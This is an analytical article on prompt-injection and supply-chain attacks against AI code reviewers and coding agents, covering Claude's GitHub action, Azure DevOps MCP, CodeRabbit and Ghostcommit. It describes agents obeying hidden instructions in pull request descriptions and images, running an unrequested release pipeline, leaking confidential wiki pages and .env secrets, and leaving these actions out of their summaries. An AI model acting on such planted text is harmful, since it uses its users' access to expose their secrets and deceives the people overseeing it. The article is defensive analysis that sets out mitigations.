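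The workflow also restricted Claude to reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments, so a deceived Claude couldn't have changed the README or committed anything. It could still have posted the false approval, and only the model's judgement protected the project against that.

Datadog's main repository had an issue-sorting workflow built on the same action. On 27 February, hackerbot-claw filed two issues there, one with instructions for Claude to label every open issue and the other with instructions to edit the file that lists who must review changes. The attacker had evidently read the workflow's prompt, since the planted text named some of its defences and included instructions to ignore them. Claude identified the first issue as malicious and went on sorting it, and it ignored the instructions in the second. According to Hamsen and colleagues, a successful injection would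 still not have reached any sensitive secret or the code.

Four refusals in four attempts are encouraging, but weak evidence that the model would resist a persistent attacker. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6, which Hamsen and colleagues cite, the chance of at least one successful injection in 100 attempts was 21.7%. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.24% of the time (1 − 0.783^(1/100)), and four in a row would fail about 99% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 had a 58.4% chance of at least one successful injection within ten attempts, or about 8% for each, yet even it would refuse four in a row about 70% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, and the attacks in Anthropic's tests may have been better or worse than these four.

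The wording differed too. Khan and RyotaK got Claude to act by using text that looked like a routine tool failure and its remedy, while the issues at Datadog contained open orders for Claude to disregard its instructions. Khan's tests also used an older model than the one at ambient-code, so it's unclear from these cases whether the wording or the model made the difference.

Datadog's experience with its other repository casts doubt on Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection was the only defence that held, because access rules limited the attack there. A workflow in that repository pasted file names from a pull request into a command, an old mistake that doesn't involve AI. Datadog's own detection system, which uses language models to check each pull request for malicious code, raised an alert 33 seconds after the first one opened. The attacker's command had already run 16 seconds before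 the alert. That command failed, but a second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker pushed a commit. Datadog's settings kept the workflow's token from changing the main branch or the release tags, and the attacker could not reach any critical secrets.

### prt-scan: theft without an agent to fool

Attackers can exploit `pull_request_target` even in projects that don't use an AI reviewer. *Six Accounts, One Actor*, by the cloud security company Wiz, documents one attacker who used six accounts to open well over 500 malicious pull requests between 11 March and 3 April 2026. Each was intended to make a project's workflow run the attacker's code. One account opened more than 475 of them in 26 hours. Wiz infers that the attacker used AI to write the code, based on the speed and on how the code fitted each project's programming language.

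Fewer than 10% of the roughly 450 attempts that Wiz analysed succeeded. Most of those were against small hobby projects and yielded tokens that soon expired. The attacker also compromised two npm packages belonging to one maintainer, and took some Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the hosting services Cloudflare and Netlify. Much of the attack code couldn't have worked, because it needed permissions that the stolen tokens lacked. Larger targets such as Sentry and OpenSearch blocked the attack by requiring approval for first-time contributors, limiting who could start a workflow, and running workflows only when certain files changed. The projects presumably set up some of those approval checks themselves, since GitHub's own check has historically not covered this trigger.

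In one theft in this campaign, the attacker's program kept running in the background after its step had finished, and minutes later it captured an Amazon secret key that a test step had just loaded. The theft was incomplete because the program missed the matching key identifier. But a project that separates reading from acting by withholding secrets from its agent's step and supplying them to a later step in the same job still depends on the agent never running such a program. Putting the later step in a separate job, on a fresh runner, removes that dependence, provided the new job doesn't load a cache that the agent's job could have altered.

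## Azure DevOps: a hidden pull request comment that borrows the reviewer's access

In most of the cases so far, the agent ran on GitHub's machines with the project's credentials. Many developers instead ask a coding agent on their own computer to review a colleague's pull request, and the agent reaches the code host through a connector that uses the developer's own account. In July 2026, Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published an attack on this setup in Azure DevOps. Text that the reviewer couldn't see led the agent to read a confidential page in another project and post it where the attacker could read it.

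The connector was Microsoft's official Azure DevOps MCP server. Manifold has a commercial interest in such findings, but outsiders can check part of this one because Microsoft publishes the server's source code. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) confirmed the code gap that Manifold described.

### What the reviewer sees and what the agent reads

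A company's Azure DevOps organisation is divided into projects, each with its own repositories, work items (tickets), wiki and pipelines (automated jobs that build, test and release software). An employee may have access to some projects but not others. The MCP server gives an agent tools for all of these resources, and the tools work with the permissions of whoever runs the agent.

Authors write pull request descriptions in Markdown, which allows HTML comments. The Azure DevOps website doesn't display those comments, so a reviewer sees an ordinary summary of the change. But the API returns the description exactly as the author typed it, and the MCP server passes that text to the agent.

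Microsoft already knew the trick, having described it in GitHub issues about six weeks before Manifold published.

### Four calls, each of them allowed

Manifold ran the demonstration on a local machine with version 2.7.0 of the server. A contributor with access to one project opened a normal-looking pull request and hid instructions in its description. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security vendor Secure.com, the researcher Francisco Rosales wrote instructions for the agent to approve the pull request, start the production release pipeline of a payments project, open a wiki page holding production secrets, and post the page's contents on the pull request. He also told the agent to leave all of this out of its summary for the reviewer.

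The reviewer then asked the agent for a review. The agent's main tool calls were these:

| Call | Could the author have made it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the pull request | Yes | Brought the hidden instructions into the prompt |
| Run a pipeline in another project | No | Started a job that the reviewer hadn't asked for |
| Read a confidential wiki page in that project | No | Brought the secret text into the prompt |
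| Post a comment on the pull request | Yes | Put the secret text where the author could read it |

The attacker needed the reviewer's access only for the two calls in the middle. The pipeline run played no part in the theft, but it could do serious harm because a release pipeline may ship software to customers. Blocking the agent from posting comments would have closed the return path for the stolen data but would not have prevented an unplanned release.

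It's unclear whether the agent also approved the pull request. *Invisible Ink* states that it followed every instruction, but the calls that The Hacker News describes don't include an approval. The connector does allow approvals. In April, Microsoft (2026) added a tool for voting on pull requests to its hosted version of the server, to bring it in line with the local version. A vote cast with this tool would presumably count as the reviewer's own, because the connector uses the reviewer's account. Colleagues would then see that a trusted person had approved the change, with no sign that a model had done it.

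Manifold got the same result with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the cause is unlikely to be a weakness in one company's software. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but neither The Hacker News nor *Invisible Ink* gives the number of attempts, so its success rate is unclear.

Azure DevOps's records would have shown nothing irregular, since the reviewer's account was allowed to do everything it did. Anyone investigating the leak from those records would probably suspect the reviewer first. The agent's log of tool calls is better evidence because it shows that the calls came one after another during a single review. The Hacker News advises teams to search those logs for pipeline runs, wiki reads and posted comments that did not belong in a review, and to scan open pull requests for hidden comments. Many teams put HTML comments in their pull request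 templates as notes to authors, so a scan should ignore comments that match the template.

### A compiler, a billing file and a senior reviewer

The term "confused deputy" comes from a case Norm Hardy described in 1988, which did not involve AI. The blog post *Day 17｜什麼是Confused Deputy？* (tdoh_ray, 2026) retells it for people who build agents. On a shared computer system run by Tymshare, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

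The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. Removing that permission would have broken the compiler, which needed it to write the statistics file. Hardy's solution was to tie each permission to the thing it applies to. The compiler would use its own permission for the statistics file and the user's permission for any file the user named. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, so the compiler couldn't have written to it on the user's behalf.

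In Manifold's attack, the agent had the compiler's role. Azure DevOps checked whether the reviewer could open the wiki page, and the calls carried no record that the request had come from the author. Under Hardy's rule, a call made because of the author's text would use the author's permissions, so the platform would have refused both calls in the middle of the table. Nobody can apply that rule exactly to a language model, because there is no reliable way to tell which sentence in the prompt led to which call. A cruder but feasible version would limit the agent during a review to material that both the author and the reviewer can open, or simply to the project under review.

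Manifold says an attacker would normally gain access this way, because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check. Teams assign reviews to people who know the system well, and they tend to have access to several projects, while a contractor or new employee may have access to only one. The attacker also has some choice of target, since the author of a pull request can usually ask particular people to review it.

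Copilot's reviewer on GitHub starts with much less access, through a token that can only read the current repository. In Azure DevOps, the agent's broad access comes from the connector's design, and Microsoft staff have presented this as a benefit. According to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Microsoft engineer Farhan Shahnewaz says the assistant "inherits exactly the developer's permissions and nothing more". He says every security team asks about this first.

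His argument holds for an honest user who tries to reach more than they are allowed to. The connector can't give a junior developer access to a project that is closed to junior developers, whereas a shared key with broad access could. But prompt injection makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions with the reviewer's permissions, so the attacker can do more when the reviewer is more senior.

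### Spotlighting, and the description that went without it

Microsoft had already built a defence against planted instructions into the Azure DevOps server. The technique, called spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from the instructions it should follow. A shared function in the server puts delimiters at the start and end of outside text before the agent receives it. Some forms of spotlighting go further and alter the text throughout, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character, so that the model can recognise any part of a long passage as untrusted.

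The tools that return wiki pages and build logs use the shared function, but the tool that returns a pull request does not, so the agent received the attacker's description with nothing to set it apart. The gap is odd because wiki pages usually come from people who already have access to the project, while the person whose work is under review writes the pull request description, which the reviewer's agent reads first.

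This omission was easy to make because each tool has to call the function itself, and a tool that doesn't still works normally, so no error alerts the developers. The Hacker News points out that as the set of tools grows, it will produce more gaps like this than anyone thinks to check. The server could instead mark all results by default as it returns them, except text it writes itself. If a developer then forgot about spotlighting, the results would have too much marking rather than too little.

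How much spotlighting would have helped here is uncertain. Manifold attacked an unmarked description and didn't report a test with a marked one. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, and The Hacker News both write that spotlighting makes prompt injection harder but doesn't rule it out, and neither gives a measured success rate. The markers are only text in the prompt, and a model may not follow them.

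Attackers can also imitate markers, as Guan did in the Comment and Control attacks. A server can make this harder by choosing new random markers for every response, which an attacker could not predict. A model could still follow text inside the markers, such as an instruction that resembles part of the team's normal review process.

Spotlighting also doesn't keep the marked text secret, because the markers are meant only to stop the agent from obeying that text. In the demonstration, the agent retrieved the wiki page through a tool that uses spotlighting and still copied the page into a comment.

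### What has to be in place

The attack needs an author who can write text in a pull request, a workflow that feeds that text to an agent, a reviewer with wider access than the author, and an agent that can run its tools without approval. The first two conditions are present whenever a team uses an agent to review pull requests, but the other two depend on choices the team can change.

Manifold confirmed that it tested with auto-approve on. If the agent had asked before each call, the reviewer could have noticed a request to run a payments pipeline while reviewing an unrelated change. Developers turn these prompts off because a review can involve dozens of harmless calls, and someone who has accepted twenty in a row may not read the next one carefully.

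Labels on the tools could reduce the number of prompts. In its April update, Microsoft announced that it was adding labels showing which of the server's tools only read data and which are destructive. An agent that used the labels could read data without asking and request approval for everything else. In Manifold's sequence, the reviewer would then get prompts for the pipeline and the comment, but not for the wiki page. The prompt for the comment might not help much, because a reviewer expects a code-review agent to post comments. The reviewer would have to read the whole comment before approving it.

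Removing tools is more reliable than asking for approval to use them. The local server can load only selected groups of tools, and a review rarely needs to run pipelines or read wikis. Without the pipeline and wiki groups, the agent could not have made either of the calls that used the reviewer's wider access. The Hacker News also recommends removing the tool for posting comments. The reviewer would then read the agent's findings privately and decide what to publish.

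The repositories would still be exposed. Manifold says the agent can access source code in other projects as well as wikis, and a review agent has to be able to read code. *Invisible Ink* therefore recommends a token limited to the project under review. This may take extra work because Azure DevOps has historically let people limit a personal access token by organisation and by type of access, such as reading code or running builds, but not by project. A team may need to create a separate account that belongs to one project and run the agent under it.

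Manifold expects more teams to have events trigger reviews, with nobody requesting each run or reading each result. A planted description would then take effect as soon as the author opened the pull request, and a leak could continue for longer before anyone noticed. But an automatic reviewer can't borrow the account of the person running it, so somebody has to choose an account for it and can choose one with limited access.

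### Two earlier cases, from 2025

Researchers had shown this pattern on two other platforms more than a year earlier. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's MCP server that began with a malicious issue in a public repository. According to Securing Intelligence's *Exploiting the Model Context Protocol* (2025), the user's agent read the issue, went through the user's other repositories, including private ones, and opened a pull request on the public repository. The pull request added an "About the Author" section to the project's front page, with the names of private projects and the user's salary and plans to move house.

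Any member of the public could have filed that issue, whereas Manifold's attacker needed an account inside the company. The attacks are otherwise very similar. In both, a person asked for routine help, and the connector's token gave access to much more than the task required. Invariant Labs attributed the problem to how agents combine tools, not to a bug in GitHub's server, so it did not expect a server patch to fix it. It recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session, similar to the advice Azure DevOps teams received in 2026.

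Also in May 2025, Legit Security reported an attack on GitLab Duo, the assistant built into the code host GitLab. Hidden text in a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request, could give Duo instructions when a colleague asked it about the change. Duo read private code with that colleague's access and put it into the address of an image in its answer. When the colleague's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server.

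GitLab responded by stopping Duo from displaying images and forms that pointed to outside sites. This closed the return path that Legit Security had used, whether or not Duo could recognise a planted instruction. Microsoft can't apply the same fix directly, because the return path in Manifold's attack was a pull request comment, and many teams want their AI reviewer to write such comments.

### Microsoft's reply, and the state of the gap since July

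Manifold reported the problem to Microsoft before publishing, and Microsoft's security team acknowledged the report. A spokesperson thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk", a description the earlier cases support. The Hacker News found no CVE for the problem in public databases and reported that Microsoft did not say whether it would assign one or change the code.

The spokesperson also stressed that the attacker must already have write access to a project and that a second person must ask an AI tool to look at the content. These conditions make the flaw less urgent than one that any stranger could exploit. The attacker would most likely be a dishonest insider or somebody using a stolen account. However, write access may not always be necessary. If a dependency-update bot copied hidden text from a library's release notes into a pull request description, an outsider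 could instruct the agent without it. The outsider couldn't read a comment posted inside the company, but could still trigger an unwanted pipeline run.

Microsoft advised customers to limit access to projects and to "review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them". Reviewing changes doesn't help against this attack, because the instructions don't appear on the page where people review them. A reviewer would have to inspect the raw Markdown of every description. Stripping HTML comments before the agent reads the text would remove these instructions without manual inspection, but it would miss instructions hidden by other means.

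Whether this counts as a vulnerability depends partly on how the term is defined. Underhill writes that the attack exploits trust between people and their assistants, not a software vulnerability. That describes the connector's wide permissions well, since they are intended, but not the missing markers. Microsoft had decided that outside text needed marking and wrote a function to do it, but didn't apply it to one of the most exposed tools. An ordinary update could fix that, though it wouldn't make the agent immune to prompt injection. The same was true of the flaw in Claude Code Security Review.

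The Hacker News checked the current source code on 21 July and found that the pull request tool still returned descriptions unmarked. The latest release at the time was version 2.8.0, from 24 June. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the technique outside Manifold's tests.

It's not clear whether Microsoft has since closed the gap. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced the hosted version's general release and mentioned that Microsoft had recently reorganised the local server's tools to match the hosted ones. That work may have replaced the faulty tool or carried the same omission into a new one. The announcement doesn't mention Manifold's finding or spotlighting.

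Manifold tested only the local server. It told The Hacker News that the cause is "in the server's code, not the transport", which would mean that the hosted version is exposed too, but Manifold didn't test this and Microsoft didn't address it. Users of the hosted version sign in through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so there is no personal access token in a file on their computer for an attacker to steal. But an agent that connects this way still has the developer's permissions, and the hidden-comment attack doesn't depend on stealing a token.

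Not everyone can move to the hosted version. According to InfoQ, Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT can't sign in to it until Entra supports the method they use to register, and Microsoft has given no date for that. Organisations whose members use personal Microsoft accounts can't use it either. Of the two agents that Manifold tested, Copilot CLI can connect to either version, but Claude Code still needs the local server.

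A team can test its own version by opening a pull request in a scratch project with an innocuous sentence in an HTML comment, asking the agent for a review, and checking the tool call log for what the server returned. If the sentence appears there without markers around the description, the flaw remains. For the local server, a developer can also check in the source code whether the pull request tool calls the shared function. Microsoft can change the hosted server without customers installing anything, so a team that relies on it would need to repeat the test from time to time.

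## CodeRabbit: a review service compromised through the tools it runs

The connector in Manifold's attack gave an agent one reviewer's access, but companies that sell AI code review as a service hold access for all their customers. They also process the customers' pull requests on their own servers. CodeRabbit is one of the largest of these companies. After a project installs CodeRabbit's app on GitHub or GitLab, the service reviews each new or updated pull request and posts comments on it.

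In January 2025, Nils Amiet of the security company Kudelski Security opened a pull request that made a CodeRabbit production server run his code and send him its credentials. He got in through an ordinary program for checking code, without having to deceive a language model. One of the credentials would have let him change the code of any GitHub project that had installed the CodeRabbit app. Amiet (2025) published the details in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* on 19 August, nearly seven months after CodeRabbit fixed the flaw.

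### A settings file that could load a program

Besides using a language model, CodeRabbit can run dozens of conventional checking programs on a change, each for a particular language or kind of mistake. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby code. Teams disagree about style, so RuboCop takes its rules from a settings file, and CodeRabbit passed it any such file it found in the repository.

A RuboCop settings file can choose rules and name extensions, which are pieces of Ruby code that RuboCop loads and runs. Teams use extensions to add their own checks, which is safe as long as they run RuboCop only on files they trust. CodeRabbit's server ran it on files from whoever had opened the pull request. Amiet's pull request contained a settings file and an extension, and RuboCop ran the extension. GitHub's "pwn request" involves the same mistake of running untrusted code from a pull request.

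Amiet did this in his own private repository, using a free trial of CodeRabbit's paid plan. An attacker could have done the same without sending any customer a suspicious pull request. The extension collected the environment variables of the process it ran in and sent them to a server Amiet controlled. CodeRabbit's network did not block the request.

Meanwhile, CodeRabbit's model reviewed the pull request as usual and posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. Even a perfect reviewer would not have stopped the attack, because the service ran RuboCop whatever the model concluded. The model did better here than in 2026, when CodeRabbit and Cursor's Bugbot both missed instructions hidden in an image.

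### What the private key opened

The environment variables included keys to CodeRabbit's Anthropic and OpenAI accounts, the address and password of its database, an encryption password, a GitLab token, and secrets for the issue tracker Jira. An attacker running code on the server could probably also have connected to the database over the internal network. Amiet looked at a few directories and files to confirm the impact, then stopped to avoid disrupting the service.

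The most dangerous item was the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app, the same kind of identity as the Claude app. To start work, CodeRabbit signs a short statement with this key. GitHub checks the signature and issues a temporary token for one installation, meaning one person's account or one organisation. The token covers the repositories the owner selected, including private ones.

GitHub can't distinguish CodeRabbit from a thief who holds the same key. When an app acts for a user, GitHub also applies that user's permissions, so the app can't write to code that the user can only read. With an installation token, only the app's permissions apply. The tokens expire quickly, but anyone with the key can request new ones at any time.

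CodeRabbit's app could read and write code, issues, pull requests and commit statuses. A thief could therefore have copied private code, rewritten a project's history, or replaced the files in its official releases with malware. The app had no permission to change workflow files, so the thief couldn't have added a workflow that reads the project's secrets. Amiet notes that the thief might still have exploited a badly written existing workflow by pushing code.

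CodeRabbit also uses its product to review its own code, so the key gave Amiet access to the company's private repositories. He listed them and could have copied them too.

### The figure of one million repositories

Amiet's title claims write access to a million repositories. He took the number from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised a million repositories in review, and didn't count them himself. When he wrote, the GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, so a million repositories would average about 12.5 per installation. That is believable, since an organisation can install the app on all its repositories.

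But Amiet thinks the advertised total probably includes projects on GitLab and on customers' own servers, which the GitHub key can't access. He reports no test of what the GitLab token could reach. He also tried the key on only a couple of installations, because checking them all would have taken thousands of requests and might have disrupted the service. The claim of a million is therefore about right in scale but may be too high for GitHub alone. The figure of 80,000 installations is better supported, since GitHub's design makes the key valid for every one.

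### CodeRabbit's reply and its repair

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025, and CodeRabbit acknowledged it the same day. *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), by CodeRabbit's chief executive, reports that the company turned off RuboCop within an hour, replaced its credentials within three hours, and released a fix within twelve. According to Amiet, the company confirmed the fix to him on 30 January.

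CodeRabbit already had a sandbox for its tools, but RuboCop was running outside it. The chief executive called this an oversight and took responsibility. An audit found no other service running outside the sandbox, and automated checks now prevent such deployments.

The reply's subtitle says that "no customer data was accessed", but the text says only that an investigation found no evidence of it. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because a thief using the key would have acted under CodeRabbit's own identity, so copying a private repository might have looked much like reviewing it. The reply doesn't explain which records the investigators checked or how long RuboCop had run outside the sandbox.

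Both posts appeared on 19 August, and neither mentions any earlier notice to customers. CodeRabbit had already replaced the key, so customers had nothing to repair, but they could have searched their projects for commits or release changes that CodeRabbit's app had no reason to make. That search would have been easier in January than in August.

CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* (September 2025) describes the design the company now uses. Each review gets its own sandbox, which holds a short-lived token for the repository under review and no other credentials. Programs in the sandbox can't reach the company's internal network. Amiet had advised isolating the tools, passing them no environment variables, and letting them contact only approved addresses. CodeRabbit follows most of this advice, but it lets tools connect to the internet when they need to.

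The repository token in the sandbox is valuable to an attacker, although CodeRabbit writes that one who broke in would find "nothing of value". If the token allows changes to code, a stranger who finds another tool that runs files from a pull request could use the token to alter the public project under review. CodeRabbit doesn't say what the token permits. It could remove this danger by giving the sandbox a read-only token and posting the review from outside the sandbox. Even so, the same kind of break-in should now expose one repository, instead of every customer's as it did before.

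### Many customers behind one server

The attacker could write any file in a pull request to their own repository. The program that read those files had access to the whole service's credentials and ran without anyone's approval, and the stolen data went out in a web request. A review service can't do much about the attacker's control of the files, because it has to read strangers' code, but CodeRabbit controlled the program's access to credentials, whether it needed approval, and whether it could send web requests.

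Amiet of Kudelski Security had earlier found that a comment on a pull request could make another AI reviewer, Qodo Merge, leak a token with write access to the repository. Projects ran Qodo Merge in their own GitHub workflows, so an attacker would have had to repeat the theft for each project. CodeRabbit pooled access to its customers' repositories, so one successful attack would have been enough to reach all of them.

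Pooling let CodeRabbit protect every customer within hours by changing its own servers, whereas each project that runs a pinned reviewer has to update it separately. A hosted service also saves projects from choosing a workflow trigger, which many have got wrong. Its customers probably face fewer of these mistakes, but one mistake by the company can affect them all, and they can't inspect its servers.

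The CodeRabbit case shows why the programs around an AI reviewer's model need as much care as the model itself, which is the focus of most advice. Amiet argues that a company running dozens of outside tools, each with its own updates, can't expect to find every feature that might run a stranger's code, so it should assume that one will and limit what that code can reach.

Qodo also had a flaw, since fixed, that could have let attackers run code remotely. Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* reports no sign that anyone exploited it. Amiet writes that other vendors he contacted, whom he doesn't name, never replied and that their products were still vulnerable in August 2025.

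### What four review services ask for

The table compares CodeRabbit with three competitors: Bugbot, from the maker of the AI code editor Cursor; the code review in OpenAI's Codex; and Anthropic's hosted review service, which is separate from its GitHub actions. The information comes from the companies' own documentation, except for Bugbot's permissions. An empty cell does not mean "none".

| Service | Access to the repository | Can it write code? | Connectors on by default | Where it runs |
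|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Read and write: code, issues, pull requests, commit statuses, checks, workflow files | Yes, on request or under rules that a project sets | Web search and past pull requests; GitHub or GitLab issues for private repositories | CodeRabbit's service, with one sandbox per review |
| Cursor Bugbot | Read and write: code, issues, pull requests, discussions, checks, workflow files | Yes, if Autofix is on | None; a team must add MCP tools | Fixes run in Cursor's cloud |
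| Codex code review | | | | OpenAI's isolated containers |
| Anthropic's managed review | Read and write: code, issues, pull requests | The review only comments, but its app has write access | | Anthropic's managed service |

The first row combines the full list of permissions as of May 2026 from CodeRabbit's setup guide, *GitHub*, with the checks and workflow files added in a later version. The connectors come from CodeRabbit's *Knowledge Base overview*. Bugbot's permissions come from the forum thread *Cursor cloud agent access to github issues*, where a user copied GitHub's permission screen. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* lists its three permissions, though the same Claude app also requests write access to workflow files.

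All three services whose permissions appear in the table ask for write access to code, even though a review mainly needs to read code and post comments. Anthropic's *Code Review* states that its findings neither approve nor block a pull request. The services ask for the extra access because each company uses one app for several products. Cursor, for example, has used a single GitHub app for Bugbot and for coding agents that push changes. Copilot's reviewer, by contrast, uses a read-only token for one repository.

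A company can still give each run less access than its app has. According to a reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, in another forum thread, *Cursor GitHub App Does Not Have Issue View or Create Permissions*, the token in a cloud agent's sandbox has narrower permissions than the app. The narrower token helps if a stranger takes over one run, but not if a thief gets the app's private key, which carries every permission the customer accepted.

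In January 2025, CodeRabbit's app did not have permission to change workflow files. It now requests that permission so that its agents can repair failing automated jobs. CodeRabbit notes that installations that only do reviews never use it, but someone who stole the app's key could use it to add a workflow that reads a project's secrets, which Amiet could not have done directly.

CodeRabbit can't use new permissions until the owner of an installation accepts them, according to its *Upgrading permissions*, so existing customers who want only reviews can presumably leave the request unanswered. New customers must accept the whole list, but they can install the app on selected repositories instead of all current and future ones, which limits the repositories a stolen key could open.

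### Connectors, settings and the right to merge

CodeRabbit's default settings provide some protection against exposing private information in public reviews. The service can draw context from GitHub issues, Jira and the tracker Linear when it reviews private repositories. For public repositories, it doesn't use Jira or Linear by default and keeps each project's issues separate, so a stranger's pull request shouldn't lead the reviewer to a company's private tickets. Web search is on by default for all repositories, however, and PromptArmor warned that search queries can carry data out.

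Teams add other connectors themselves and choose which tools CodeRabbit may use, according to CodeRabbit's *Connect MCP servers*. The connection to Atlassian's products requests only permission to read and search. CodeRabbit can also reach connectors inside a company's private network through a tunnel, which extends the service's pooled access beyond that customer's code to its internal systems.

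In September 2026, CodeRabbit began accepting settings written as a TypeScript program, which can adapt a review to the pull request (CodeRabbit, 2026). The settings can come from the head branch, so the service now evaluates code that the pull request's author may have written. CodeRabbit documents limits on what such a program can do, but the earlier compromise through RuboCop's extensions is a reason to test those limits thoroughly.

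These programs can load shared settings from another repository. If the head branch refers to one, CodeRabbit checks that both the pull request's author and the person who started the review can read it. This is close to Hardy's rule for the compiler, and the Azure DevOps connector has no similar check. A separate option, off by default, lets private repositories on GitLab and Bitbucket supply context to reviews of public ones. Turning it on would recreate the danger Tidebook faced when its reviewer could read the private billing system.

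Bugbot handles settings more strictly. According to Cursor's *Bugbot*, it reads its settings file only from the base branch, so a pull request can't change the settings for its own review. The file can restrict automatic fixes but can't turn them on if the team has turned them off. Cursor doesn't make the same promise for BUGBOT.md, the file in which a project writes its review rules. On team plans, Bugbot reviews pull requests from all contributors to an enabled repository, including people outside the team, so it routinely reads text from outsiders.

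Since September 2026, a project has also been able to set rules under which CodeRabbit merges low-risk changes once the required checks and reviews pass. In October the company added a setting that stops authors from ordering CodeRabbit to approve their own pull requests, but it is off by default. A project that counts CodeRabbit's approval towards its merge rule should turn this setting on first.

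Codex's best-documented protection is the environment it runs in. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* requires a project to set up Codex cloud, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in that environment. During setup, the container can use the network and the project's secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the project allows internet access. If reviews run under the same rules, code planted in a pull request would have no access to project secrets during the agent phase and no direct way to send data out. The setup phase needs separate care because any pull request code that runs then would have access to the secrets and the network.

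## Ghostcommit: instructions hidden in an image that reviewers did not read

CodeRabbit was compromised in 2025 through a program that ran a stranger's file. Eighteen months later, researchers got a harmful instruction past the same service by hiding it in a picture that the service didn't open. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published the attack, which they called Ghostcommit, on 11 July 2026 in *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.* Neither CodeRabbit nor Cursor's Bugbot flagged the pull request containing the picture. After the merge, a coding agent opened the picture during an unrelated task and copied a developer's secrets into new code.

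### From the pull request to the leak

The pull request added an AGENTS.md file with an ordinary-looking coding convention, which referred agents to an image in the project's documentation. The harmful instruction was text inside that image. *AI Security Incident Case*, an account of the attack by the security company NSFOCUS, explains that the diff shows the image only as a binary file, which human reviewers don't usually open.

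Nothing happened when a maintainer merged the change. Later, a developer asked a coding agent to write a routine module. The agent read the convention, opened the image and followed its instruction to copy the contents of the project's .env file into the new code. Developers keep passwords and keys in this file and normally keep it out of the repository. The agent wrote the secrets in a disguised form that secret scanners didn't recognise. Once the developer published the new code, the attacker could read the secrets.

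| | During review | During the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | CodeRabbit or Bugbot | Cursor, Antigravity or Claude Code |
| What it read | The text of the change, but not the image | The instruction file and the image |
| Access to the .env file | None, if the file stayed out of the repository | Yes |
| Who started it | The pull request, or someone requesting a review | A trusted developer |
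| Result | No warning | Leaks in Cursor and Antigravity, refusal in Claude Code |

A reviewer running on a vendor's servers couldn't have leaked the .env file even if it had followed the instruction. The attack works because the agent that checks the change and the agent that acts on it are different programs with different access. Confining the coding agent to the project's folder wouldn't help, because the .env file is usually there.

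The developer has one more chance to notice, since the new code contains a value that the task didn't call for. But a developer who skims generated code, or sees that the program works, may well publish it. If the repository is private, the attacker would also need an account that can read the code, as in the Azure DevOps case.

### Why the AI reviewers raised nothing

ASSET also tested the attack without the image, putting the instruction to leak the .env file in the pull request as plain text. Both reviewers flagged it as a high-severity problem before the merge, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), a software vendor's analysis, reports that the reviewers missed even an openly malicious instruction when it was inside the image. The attacker didn't need subtle wording because the text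 never reached the reviewing model.

Both products left images out by default. NSFOCUS attributes this to a decision about what the tools should review, not to any weakness in the models, which can read text in images. The decision was reasonable when only people looked at the images in a repository, because reading every screenshot costs money and an image has no lines for a review comment to attach to. But coding agents now open images as part of their work, so an image can contain instructions for them.

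Images go unreviewed whether a product skips them or can't process them, but the fix differs. An administrator may be able to change a setting that excludes images. If the product gives its model only text, the vendor has to change the product, and until then a person has to open the images.

In the Azure DevOps attack, the agent read text that the person couldn't see. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text, describes the same mismatch on GitHub. Ghostcommit adds a mismatch between two agents, because the coding agent reads an image that the AI reviewer did not. A team that relies on its AI reviewer to catch what people can't see assumes that the reviewer reads everything the coding agent will read later.

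ASSET examined 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories. Of the merged pull requests, 73% reached the default branch without substantive review by a person or a bot, according to NSFOCUS. That figure probably overstates an outsider's chances of getting an unreviewed change merged, because maintainers often merge their own work without review, whereas somebody has to decide to accept a stranger's pull request. It's a better guide to what an attacker with a stolen maintainer account could get merged.

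### Whether reading images would be enough

The ASSET researchers want review tools to inspect images and other files that aren't code, Shimul Sood reports in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* for Digital Trends. Such inspection would have exposed their own attack, at least the version with openly malicious wording. Other research suggests that a determined attacker could still hide an instruction from a reviewer that opens images.

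Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show an instruction when software shrinks them. Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits used such pictures to steal users' data from several products, including Google's Gemini CLI. A maintainer who opened one of these pictures would see nothing wrong. An AI reviewer might also miss the instruction if it shrinks pictures differently from the coding agent.

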